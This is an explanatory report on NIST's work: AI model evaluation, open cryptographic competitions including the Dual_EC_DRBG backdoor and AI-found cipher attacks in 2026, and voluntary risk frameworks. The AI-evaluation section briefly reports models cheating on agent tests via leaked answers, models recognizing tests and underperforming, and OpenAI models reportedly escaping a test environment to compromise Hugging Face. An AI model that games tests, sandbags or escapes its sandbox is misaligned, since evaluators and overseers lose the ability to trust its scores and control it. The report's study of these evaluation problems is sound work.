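- **Cheating.** The center has published a write-up on how models cheat in agent tests, according to CAISI's research blog. A model that finds the answer lying around in its test environment earns a point without showing the skill.
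- **The wrong target.** A test may measure something other than what people care about. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. But as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) points out, the network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built way in.

Most of these errors shift scores in a known direction. Leaks and cheating inflate a score, while poor prompting and tight budgets lower it. When testing for a dangerous ability, errors that lower the score are worse, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

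### Uplift and unseen data

The center's newest draft tackles the wrong-target problem for weapons and cyberattacks. A model might score well on biology questions and still provide no uplift, because a competent person could find the same help in a library. On November 24, 2026 the center published the draft, SP 2400-801, and asked for comments by February 22, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

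The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment. Researchers assign people at random to attempt a task with the model or without it, and compare how many succeed. The trouble is that people are expensive. Take an invented study with 30 people in each group, in which 12 succeed with the model and 6 without. The success rate has doubled, from 20 to 40 percent. But the 95 percent margin on that 20-point difference is

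1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.23,

or 23 points, so the study cannot rule out that the model made no difference. With 120 people in each group the margin would be about 11 points, but a study of that size could take months to recruit and run. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Nor can researchers ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to use a harmless task and argue that it is similar enough.

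NIST has also applied its face recognition approach more directly to AI. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not the AI center, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers may submit models for testing on data that NIST withholds from them. Researchers who contribute data sets learn how leading models perform on them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST plans four phases and will accept only a few outside models at first.

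In AITE's first few tasks, models that handle both images and text will analyze pictures from quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST warned against reading much into early results, since so few tasks cannot predict general performance. The tasks have little to do with the dangers that the AI center studies, but experts who need a model for their own field can supply the questions, and they are the people most likely to act on the answers.

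Test questions for AI models are harder to keep secret than the photographs used to test face recognition, which never leave NIST's computers. The AI center tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it had to send even its private questions outside NIST. Whether those questions stay secret depends partly on how the services handle them.

### How far the comparison with physical measurement goes

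The center's combined score has no fixed unit like micrograms per liter, which laboratories use to measure lead in water and which means the same thing in every laboratory and every year. Zero on the center's scale is arbitrary, and a model's score depends on the benchmarks and the other models in the calculation. "Eight months behind" is easier to understand, but a month is not a fixed amount of ability. If American companies speed up, a Chinese model can fall further behind in ability without falling further behind in months.

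The reference is also less reliable than the water laboratory's certified sample. When the center set up GLM-5.2, it checked its setup against scores that Z.ai had published for its own model. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty installation, but no neutral body had certified those scores.

Reference samples stay stable for years, but benchmarks become less useful as models improve. DeepSeek R1 scored 58 percent on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 high school competition problems. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 100 percent, so the test could no longer measure further improvement. The models change just as fast. Kimi K3, which outscored GLM-5.2 on the exploit test, was released eight days after the date of the center's GLM-5.2 report.

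Even so, independent laboratories can check one another's results without an agreed unit. AISI used its own set of 70 cyber tests and found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, the same match the center reported. When two teams using different tests reach the same ranking, the ranking probably reflects the models rather than one team's choices. Exact scores are less consistent. The center's July 8 report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, and the July 23 joint assessment scored it at 24 percent without explaining the change.

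The comparison with lead in water fails most clearly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. A water sample contains the same amount of lead whether or not anyone measures it. A model that notices its mailbox is fake might resist a hijacking attempt that would succeed in a real office, and one that recognizes a test of dangerous skills might perform below its ability. Adding more questions would not fix this, since the same bias would affect them all. Models can also interfere with the test itself. PYMNTS noted that AITE's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, the platform from which the center downloads Chinese models.

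## Open competitions for cryptographic standards

An encryption algorithm behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so NIST can publish a candidate in full and let anyone try to break it. NIST has chosen its main encryption standards this way since 1997. Many people had distrusted the standard that NBS issued in the 1970s, and NIST wanted the next one to be above suspicion.

### The Data Encryption Standard

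A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of zeros and ones (bits), and anyone with the key can unscramble it. In 1973 NBS asked the public for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. Nobody sent anything suitable, so it asked again in 1974, and IBM offered a design. NBS had almost no cryptographers of its own, so it asked the National Security Agency (NSA) for advice. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones.

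NBS published the result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in January 1977. Its key had 56 bits, whereas Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher, had used 128. According to a once-classified NSA history, the NSA had pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so losing eight bits made the search 256 times easier. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Almost nobody but a large intelligence agency could afford such a machine.

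Critics also worried that eight tables inside DES, which swap one group of bits for another, could hold a *backdoor*, a deliberate weakness that only its maker knows how to use. IBM had consulted NSA about the tables, and neither would publish the reasons for the numbers in them. The tables turned out to be strong. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers, and DES resisted it far better than similar designs did. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers knew of the attack in 1974, chose the tables to withstand it, and kept quiet about it after discussions with NSA.

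The critics were therefore right about the key, but they were wrong about the tables and had no way to find that out for some fifteen years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the argument about the key by building a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

### How the AES competition worked

No one can prove that a practical cipher is secure. The best evidence of its security is that many skilled people have tried hard to break it and failed. NIST designed the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to attract such people and give them everything they needed.

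NIST published the rules in September 1997. A candidate had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST would judge security first, then efficiency, mainly in speed and memory, and then qualities such as simplicity. Anyone in any country could enter. Entrants had to supply a full specification, working code, the reasons for their design and every attack on it they knew of. They also had to promise that if their cipher won, everyone could use it without paying royalties.

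NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15 as complete. It published them in August 1998 and asked for attacks. The other entrants, who understood the designs best and gained most from a rival's failure, did much of the work. At the first conference, cryptographers in the audience broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, on the day its designers presented it.

A year later NIST cut the field to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Nobody had found a practical attack on any of them, so choosing among them required judgment. In a straw poll at the last conference, 86 people favored Rijndael and 59 favored Serpent. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It explained the choice in a report of more than a hundred pages, so people who preferred Serpent could see the tradeoff. NIST acknowledged that Serpent had the larger safety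 margin but found Rijndael fast on a wider range of equipment.

NSA took part in this contest too, measuring how fast the finalists ran in hardware, and NIST published the figures. In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, including top secret documents if the key was long enough. The approval is fairly good evidence that NSA knew of no practical break, since a foreign agency might have found the same one.

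### SHA-3 and the post-quantum contest

NIST's next contest was for a *hash function*, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Software uses these fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a contract or a program, so it should be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. NSA had designed NIST's existing hash standards, SHA-1 and SHA-2. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended, which raised concerns about SHA-2 because the two are similar. NIST opened the competition for SHA-3 in 2007 and in 2012 chose Keccak, from a team that again included Daemen. SHA-2 was still considered secure, and NIST kept it as a standard alongside SHA-3. One reason NIST gave for choosing Keccak was that it works so differently from SHA-2 that a single new attack would be unlikely to defeat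 both.

The third contest sought cryptography that could resist quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, the two main *public-key* systems, which let strangers agree on a secret key or sign a document over an open network. Nobody has built one large enough yet, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so NIST asked in December 2016 for replacements that ordinary computers could run.

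| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for entries | Sept. 1997 | Nov. 2007 | Dec. 2016 |
| Submissions | 21 | 64 | 82 |
| First round | 15 (Aug. 1998) | 51 (Dec. 2008) | 69 (Dec. 2017) |
| Second round | 5 (Aug. 1999) | 14 (July 2009) | 26 (Jan. 2019) |
| Third round | none | 5 (Dec. 2010) | 15 (July 2020) |
| Choice | Rijndael (Oct. 2000) | Keccak (Oct. 2012) | four algorithms (July 2022), HQC (Mar. 2025) |
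| First standard | Nov. 2001 | Aug. 2015 | Aug. 2024 |

NIST planned from the start to pick several post-quantum winners. It published three standards on August 13, 2024 (NIST, *PQC Standardization Process*, 2017). FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given location. FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, a slower signature scheme built only from hash functions.

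In March 2025 NIST added HQC as a backup method for agreeing on keys. HQC uses error-correcting codes, so it could still work if someone breaks lattice-based cryptography. NIST again gave its reasons in writing. According to *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*, NIST's report explains why the agency chose HQC over a similar design called BIKE and why it passed over Classic McEliece, an old and trusted system with very large keys.

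HQC, the backup algorithm, is behind schedule. SecurityWeek reported that NIST had planned a draft standard for early 2026 and a final one for 2027, but HQC was still unfinished on December 4, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). A fourth standard, FIPS 206, for the lattice signature scheme Falcon, has also been slow. In a 2025 talk, *FIPS 206 Status Update*, Perlner described the draft as written and awaiting approval, but NIST still listed the standard as in development in June 2026.

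NIST is also running a separate competition for more signature schemes, mostly ones that don't use lattices. It accepted 40 candidates in 2023. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists the 14 that passed the first round. NIST cut the field to nine in May 2026 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026).

### Rainbow and SIKE

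Two of the 15 designs in the third round of NIST's post-quantum competition were broken in 2022. One was Rainbow, which was among the three finalists for signatures and had a basic design that was 17 years old. In February, Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, was broken even later. NIST advanced it to a fourth round on July 5. On July 30 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem that SIKE's designers had not connected with the scheme. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real web traffic, but the attack did not expose those users because the companies had combined SIKE with an established method.

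The breaks show that the method works. Academics found both flaws before NIST had standardized either scheme, and they published enough detail for anyone to check. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, said that newly found flaws had eliminated at least one algorithm in every round (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*).

But Rainbow had survived more than four years of the contest and SIKE nearly five, and both were broken without a quantum computer. If two of 15 finalists and alternates can fail that late, surviving for a few years is weaker evidence of security than it seems. The failure rate does not apply directly to the winners, because NIST had already preferred designs whose mathematics more people had studied for longer. The failures still justify choosing winners that rest on different problems, so that one discovery cannot break them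 all, and they make the delay to HQC more serious.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

While NIST was running open contests for some standards, it was still taking others from committees. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, became the worst embarrassment in NIST's history. It generated the random numbers that encryption software needs to make keys, by stretching a short secret into a long stream of bits. An attacker who can predict that stream can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

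NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG among four generators in a June 2006 publication. The design came from NSA through a banking standards committee. The generator uses two published constants, P and Q, both points on an elliptic curve. It holds a secret number, its *state*. At each step it combines the state with Q to produce an output, and with P to produce the next state.

The same relation works with the remainders left when powers of ordinary numbers are divided by 23. In this example, Q = 5, P = 10, and the secret state is 4.

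- The output is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- The next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18.

An eavesdropper sees only the output, 4. But the person who chose the constants made P by raising Q to the third power (5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10) and kept the number 3 secret. That person can raise the output to the same power (4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18) to get the next state, 18, and then compute every later output. This works because (Q^s)^d = (Q^d)^s = P^s, where s is the state and d is the secret power.

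Anyone could find d by trial and error with numbers this small, but the real constants are too large for that, so only someone who had built the relation in from the start would know d. The real generator also dropped 16 bits from each output, but someone who knew d could try all 65,536 possibilities and check them against the next output.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack in a short talk at a cryptography conference. Without accusing anyone, they pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have kept d, and that nobody could tell. A simple remedy is to derive such constants from a public phrase by a public procedure, which prevents a hidden relation. Emails that NIST released years later show that one of its cryptographers had asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contractor replied that NSA had vetoed generating it in a more open way.

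NIST left the generator in the standard, with an optional method for users to make their own constants. The security company RSA had made the generator the default in a widely sold software kit, although most experts assumed that nobody would use it because it was far slower than the alternatives. Reuters reported in December 2013 that NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included making it the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

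In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The Times linked this effort to the standard NIST published in 2006. Within days NIST advised against using the standard's Dual_EC_DRBG generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of the revised standard. No one has shown publicly that NSA kept d. But in 2015 the network company Juniper found that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers worked out that the intruders had replaced Juniper's own Q with a different one, which let anyone who knew the matching d read the traffic.

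NIST's outside visiting committee asked seven experts, including RSA co-inventor Ron Rivest and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, to examine what had gone wrong. The committee reported in July 2014 that NIST had leaned too heavily on NSA's expertise. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more openly and be ready to reject NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST published the principles it now follows for cryptographic standards, which put transparency and openness first.

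The law still requires NIST to consult NSA, and some cryptographers remain suspicious. In 2022 Daniel J. Bernstein, who had helped design several post-quantum candidates, sued NIST for records of its dealings with NSA over the contest.

The affair also affected SHA-3. In August 2013, after the competition had ended, a NIST scientist proposed changing one of Keccak's settings to make it faster but somewhat less secure. Keccak's designers did not object, and at another time the proposal might have drawn little attention. After the September disclosures, NIST dropped the change because it would have meant standardizing a different version from the one cryptographers had spent four years trying to break.

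### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

For decades, perhaps a few hundred people were able to attack a new cipher, and in 2026 AI models became able to do so too. On July 28 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one of the nine signature schemes that NIST had advanced in May. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also sped up an attack on a reduced version of AES that scrambles data in seven rounds. The result does not threaten the real standard, whose 128-bit version uses ten rounds.

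HAWK had survived three years and two rounds of public scrutiny, so the absence of a known break may have been weaker evidence of security than people thought. It will be stronger evidence once AI models have also tried and failed to find one.

The next results concerned the standards themselves. On November 30 Anthropic published papers on lattices that included a new quantum attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains what they mean. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which keeps their keys small. The attack exploits that structure. For a lattice whose structured blocks have size n, and a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows roughly as

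n^(c·log₂ n) = 2^(c·(log₂ n)²),

where c is a constant. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64c to 81c, or by about 27 percent. Against an attack that takes 2^(c·n) steps, the same change would double the exponent. Bigger blocks therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

However, the attack is useless at the sizes in use. Against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, whereas trying every 128-bit key takes only 2^128 attempts. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so n stays at 256. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits likewise concluded that the attack does not break lattice cryptography. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) goes through the standards one by one. CIRG expects improvements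 to the attack soon but does not know whether they will reduce the number of operations needed against the real standards. It advised users to keep moving to these standards and urged NIST to standardize alternatives based on other mathematics.

### The request to pause

A different set of discoveries caused the alarm of early December. On December 2, NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, mistakenly linked the warning to the lattice papers, which was a natural guess at the time.

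The next day The New York Times reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Citing people familiar with the matter, the Times said the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with NSA (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed the main points. He reported that the companies had told both NSA and NIST's AI center that progress was faster than expected, and that officials feared China might steal the work. He could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

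Anthropic and OpenAI answered in a joint statement on December 5. They said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also said they were moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

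This resembles what happened in 1974, when IBM kept a new attack secret after talking to NSA. Secrecy makes more sense this time, because billions of devices depend on the weak systems and their owners need time to replace them. The government has also told the public that a problem exists and what to do about it. But outsiders are again relying on the word of NSA and a few companies for how serious the problem is.

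### Which NIST standards are affected

Anthropic and OpenAI said that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it was confident in those standards after assessing Anthropic's published results. Others can check the published part of that judgment, and CIRG's cryptographers independently reached a similar view.

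Neither the companies nor the government has named the weak systems, but they probably include at least one of NIST's older standards, because NIST has standardized most of the public-key cryptography in use on the internet, including RSA signatures and the elliptic curve P-256. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from NSA's instructions that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA might be safe for now. Google then announced that from March 15, 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates that depend on certificate authorities' P-256 keys, but as Johnson notes, it gave no reason.

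This evidence is circumstantial, but it supports the same conclusion. NSA generated P-256 in the 1990s, without a contest, from a starting number it never explained, and some cryptographers have distrusted it ever since. A backdoor is still an unlikely explanation for the trouble in 2026. Valsorda's inference also covers Curve25519, which Bernstein designed without NSA and whose constants he fully explained, and the two companies locate the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics.

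In response, NIST plans to retire its older algorithms sooner. Its November 2024 draft schedule allowed P-256 until 2035. An executive order has since moved the deadline for federal systems to 2030, and NIST told Johnson that a faster timetable was coming.

### What could carry over to AI tests

The AI center could easily adopt some of this procedure, such as publishing its criteria before it sees any results and explaining its choices in writing. It already does some of both. It could also hold contests, though these would work better for tests than for models. Research groups would submit benchmarks or simulated offices, and their rivals would look for leaked answers, mislabeled questions and ways for a model to pass without doing the task. The center could also hold a contest for filters that protect agents from hijacking, with every filter defending the same open-weight model.

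CIRG has suggested borrowing another practice, one that would help both cryptographers and AI testers. It wants AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack, like a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, means little unless people know how hard the testers tried.

Closed frontier models are much harder to judge this way. A cipher's designers publish everything except the key, so anyone can try to break the cipher without permission. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through a service whose owner may refuse them access or change the model overnight. A jailbreak may therefore stop working within days, while Beullens's attack on Rainbow will always work on the version it was designed to break.

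Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break. If a designer claims that an attack must take 2^128 steps and someone finds one that takes 2^100, the claim is false, even though no computer could carry out the attack. No developer can put a comparable number on how hard its model is to misuse. Some results are harder to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code, but that a subtle speedup may need a formal proof and experts to read it. A working jailbreak is similarly easy to check, given access to the model, but a claim that a model would help someone build a weapon is harder to check, and no formal proof could settle it.

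Timing may be the biggest obstacle. NIST's contests took four to eight years from the call for submissions to the final standard, and they exposed most of the bad designs before anyone relied on them. AI companies release new models every few months. If the AI center found a reliable way to get weapons advice out of a model that millions of people already use, it would have to choose, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December, between publishing the method, which would help attackers, and withholding it, which would mean asking everyone to trust the finding without being able to check it.

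## Writing voluntary frameworks with industry

NIST writes frameworks together with the organizations that will use them. These frameworks give advice on problems such as protecting a hospital or a power company, and the advice has to be flexible because no two organizations have the same equipment, staff and budget. An encryption standard, by contrast, has to be exact, because computers that follow different versions cannot read each other's messages. The best-known framework is the Cybersecurity Framework of 2014, which NIST wrote because Congress could not agree on a law.

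### Making the Cybersecurity Framework

In 2012 the Senate considered a bill to protect *critical infrastructure*, the systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water and banking. The first version would have let the Department of Homeland Security set security requirements for the most important operators. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed it as regulation. The sponsors then made the requirements voluntary, but the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed in August and again in November. According to the Congressional Research Service, that Congress passed no law on the subject.

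Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed on February 12, 2013, gave NIST one year to produce a voluntary cybersecurity framework with industry. The White House's *Cybersecurity* explains that NIST was to build it from existing standards and practices. In slides about the order, NIST said it had been given the job because it was non-regulatory and unbiased and had a long history of working with companies. Companies had less to fear from describing their weak points to NIST than to a regulator, which might use the information as evidence against them.

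NIST published its questions on February 26 and asked for answers by April 8. It received hundreds, from individuals, large corporations and trade associations. Staff sorted the answers into themes and took these to a workshop in Pittsburgh in May. NIST held five workshops before the framework came out, according to its *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014). In October it released a draft and took comments for 45 days. It published the final version on February 12, 2014, exactly a year after the order. That December, Congress wrote NIST's role into law and kept the framework voluntary.

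NIST revised the document the same way. For version 1.1, published in 2018, it received 105 replies to its first questions, more than 120 comments on one draft and more than 85 on the next. More than 1,200 people attended its workshops in 2016 and 2017. NIST said the 105 replies represented thousands of organizations, because trade associations had written for all their members. But this means the staff of a few associations wrote much of what NIST read, and a small company may never have seen the letter sent in its name. NIST began work on version 2.0 in 2022, and its *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Cybersecurity RFI* (2022) invited people to correct its list of themes before drafting started.

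### How it works

The framework is mostly a list of *outcomes*, short statements of what a well-protected organization achieves. NIST does not prescribe how to achieve them, but it links each one to more detailed standards. It groups the outcomes into categories, and the categories into broad *functions*. Version 1.0 had five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, has 106 outcomes in 22 categories. It extended the framework from critical infrastructure to organizations of every kind and gave more attention to suppliers. It also added a sixth function, Govern, which covers who is responsible for security and how much risk the organization will accept. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, puts this kind of governance at the center of all risk management.

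An organization uses the list by writing a *current profile* of the outcomes it achieves now and a *target profile* of the outcomes it wants to achieve. It then bases a plan of work on the difference between them.

A hypothetical water utility has 9,000 customers and $30,000 to spend on security this year. Its manager first decides that the profiles will cover the computers that control the pumps and the chlorine. She then interviews the operators and fills in a table. The full table would have many more rows.

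| Function | Outcome | Current profile | Target profile | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Someone answers for cyber risk | Nobody does | The operations manager reports to the board every quarter | $2,000 |
| Identify | Staff keep a list of hardware | Old purchase records | A list of every controller, computer and modem | $5,000 |
| Protect | The system checks who is logging in | One shared password for remote access | Personal accounts with a second login step | $6,000 |
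| Detect | Someone watches the network for intruders | Nobody does | An outside firm watches day and night | $24,000 |
| Respond | Staff follow a plan in an emergency | They phone the equipment vendor | A written plan, with a drill every year | $4,000 |
| Recover | Staff can restore the controls | They have never tried | They restore the pumps within eight hours in a drill | $9,000 |

Closing every gap would cost $50,000. Everything except the monitoring costs $26,000, so the board approves those five items and puts off the monitoring until next year. Whether that is the right choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and the framework gives no formula for estimating either. Next year the manager updates the current profile and repeats the comparison.

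NIST also describes four *tiers* of how methodically an organization manages risk: Partial (1), Risk Informed (2), Repeatable (3) and Adaptive (4). The utility is at tier 1 because it deals with problems as they come up. It could reach tier 3 with a written policy that staff regularly follow and review, though a methodical organization can still get hacked.

Writing profiles takes time that a small utility may not have. In August 2026 NIST released a draft guide to using AI for this work (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*).

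### Who uses it, and does it help?

Much of the early evidence on use comes from Tenable, a company that sells security software. In 2016 Tenable and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security sponsored a survey of 338 IT and security professionals. Friedman reported that 84 percent of them worked for organizations with some security framework, and that 43 percent had adopted NIST's or planned to within a year. Among those already using it, 64 percent applied some of the recommended controls but not all, according to Tenable. CU Times (2016) reported that only about 20 percent called their organization "very mature" in its use, and that more than half of adopters needed significant investment to conform fully. Tenable's *Trends in Cybersecurity Frameworks and Foundational Controls* describes a follow-up survey of 324 decision makers, which found that adoption of frameworks in general had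 stalled but NIST's had still gained users.

Companies adopted the voluntary framework for different reasons. JD Supra reported that 70 percent considered it best practice, 29 percent said a business partner required it, and 28 percent cited a federal contract. Respondents could give more than one reason, so the figures overlap, but for many of these companies the framework was a condition of doing business.

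The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how widely the framework was used in critical infrastructure. The government divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with one or two agencies in charge of helping it. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), eight years after the framework came out, agencies had measured its adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and done nothing in the other nine. The agencies had a reasonable excuse, since they can learn what companies do only through surveys and what industry groups choose to share, as Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022) points out. Health officials also said that COVID-19 and a rise in ransomware had used up their time. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* of 2018 had already reported that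 some companies were kept from adopting the framework by a lack of money or skilled staff, and others by conflicting rules or more urgent work.

Evidence that the framework reduces harm is weaker. The best figure GAO found came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which assessed 146 water utilities and found that their use of the recommended controls had risen by about 32 percent. These utilities had asked for the assessment, so they were probably more motivated than most, and the figure doesn't show whether they had fewer break-ins.

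Counting break-ins would take a much larger study. Suppose that 5 percent of water utilities suffer a serious break-in each year and that the new controls halve the risk. Among 146 utilities, that would mean about four break-ins a year instead of seven, a difference that luck could easily produce. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect within a year, researchers would have to follow about 900 utilities with the controls and 900 without. They would also have to account for company size, because big companies adopt frameworks more often and attract more attackers. Industrial Cyber's *GAO says agencies must fully adopt NIST framework for critical infrastructure protection* quotes GAO's 2020 conclusion that how much the sectors' protection had improved would remain "largely unknown" until agencies reported improvements. Two years later, the agencies for 11 of the 16 sectors still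 could not name any improvements.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for AI, and NIST reused its method. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes developing the framework through a request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two drafts. The work took 18 months, and more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST published the framework on January 26, 2023.

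NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, a county might want a chatbot to answer questions about welfare benefits. Under Govern, it would name an official who can switch the chatbot off. Under Map, it would write down who will use the chatbot and how a wrong answer could hurt them, such as by making a family miss a deadline. Under Measure, it might test the chatbot on 500 real questions and find 20 wrong answers, or 4 percent. At that rate, 30,000 questions a year would produce 1,200 wrong answers. Under Manage, the county would decide whether to launch, fix or drop the chatbot, or to send the riskiest questions to a human.

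NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These can conflict. The county could make its chatbot more accurate by letting it read applicants' files, but the applicants would lose some privacy. NIST leaves such tradeoffs to the user and does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the county must decide whether 4 percent is too many.

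In July 2024 NIST added a profile for *generative AI*, which produces text, images or other content. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026) lists the profile's 12 risks, which range from help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to *confabulation*, in which a model confidently states things that are untrue. NIST suggests more than 200 actions in response. One is to have a plan for halting the development or use of a system that poses an unacceptable risk, though the developer decides what counts as unacceptable.

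The evidence of uptake is weaker for the AI framework than for the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST publishes examples from organizations that use the AI framework, but these come from willing users and don't show how many others have ignored it. Some state laws cite it, which gives companies a reason to adopt it that has little to do with its contents.

Version 1.0 is still current. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove certain topics. NIST has also been writing profiles for particular uses, and in April 2026 it announced one for critical infrastructure. It might cover systems such as robots with fail-safe controllers and AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Concept Note*). A profile would help a power company tell its suppliers what it needs from such a system before buying one. But companies are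 not waiting for the profile, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warned in December that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

NIST held another workshop in May 2026, where more than 400 people discussed how to handle AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. NIST plans to update its incident response guidelines and may write new material for model developers.

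### Too general to fail?

The framework's defenders say that companies follow it because it is flexible and because they helped to write it. Many commenters on the 2022 revision praised the framework's flexibility, according to PubKGroup's *Industry Urges NIST to Preserve Key Attributes in Updating its Cybersecurity Framework*. The accounting firm PwC recommended the framework to company directors in an endorsement that NIST collected. Exact rules also become outdated. In 2003, NIST guidance encouraged organizations to make people change their passwords regularly, but NIST reversed that advice in 2017 because people had responded by choosing weak, predictable passwords.

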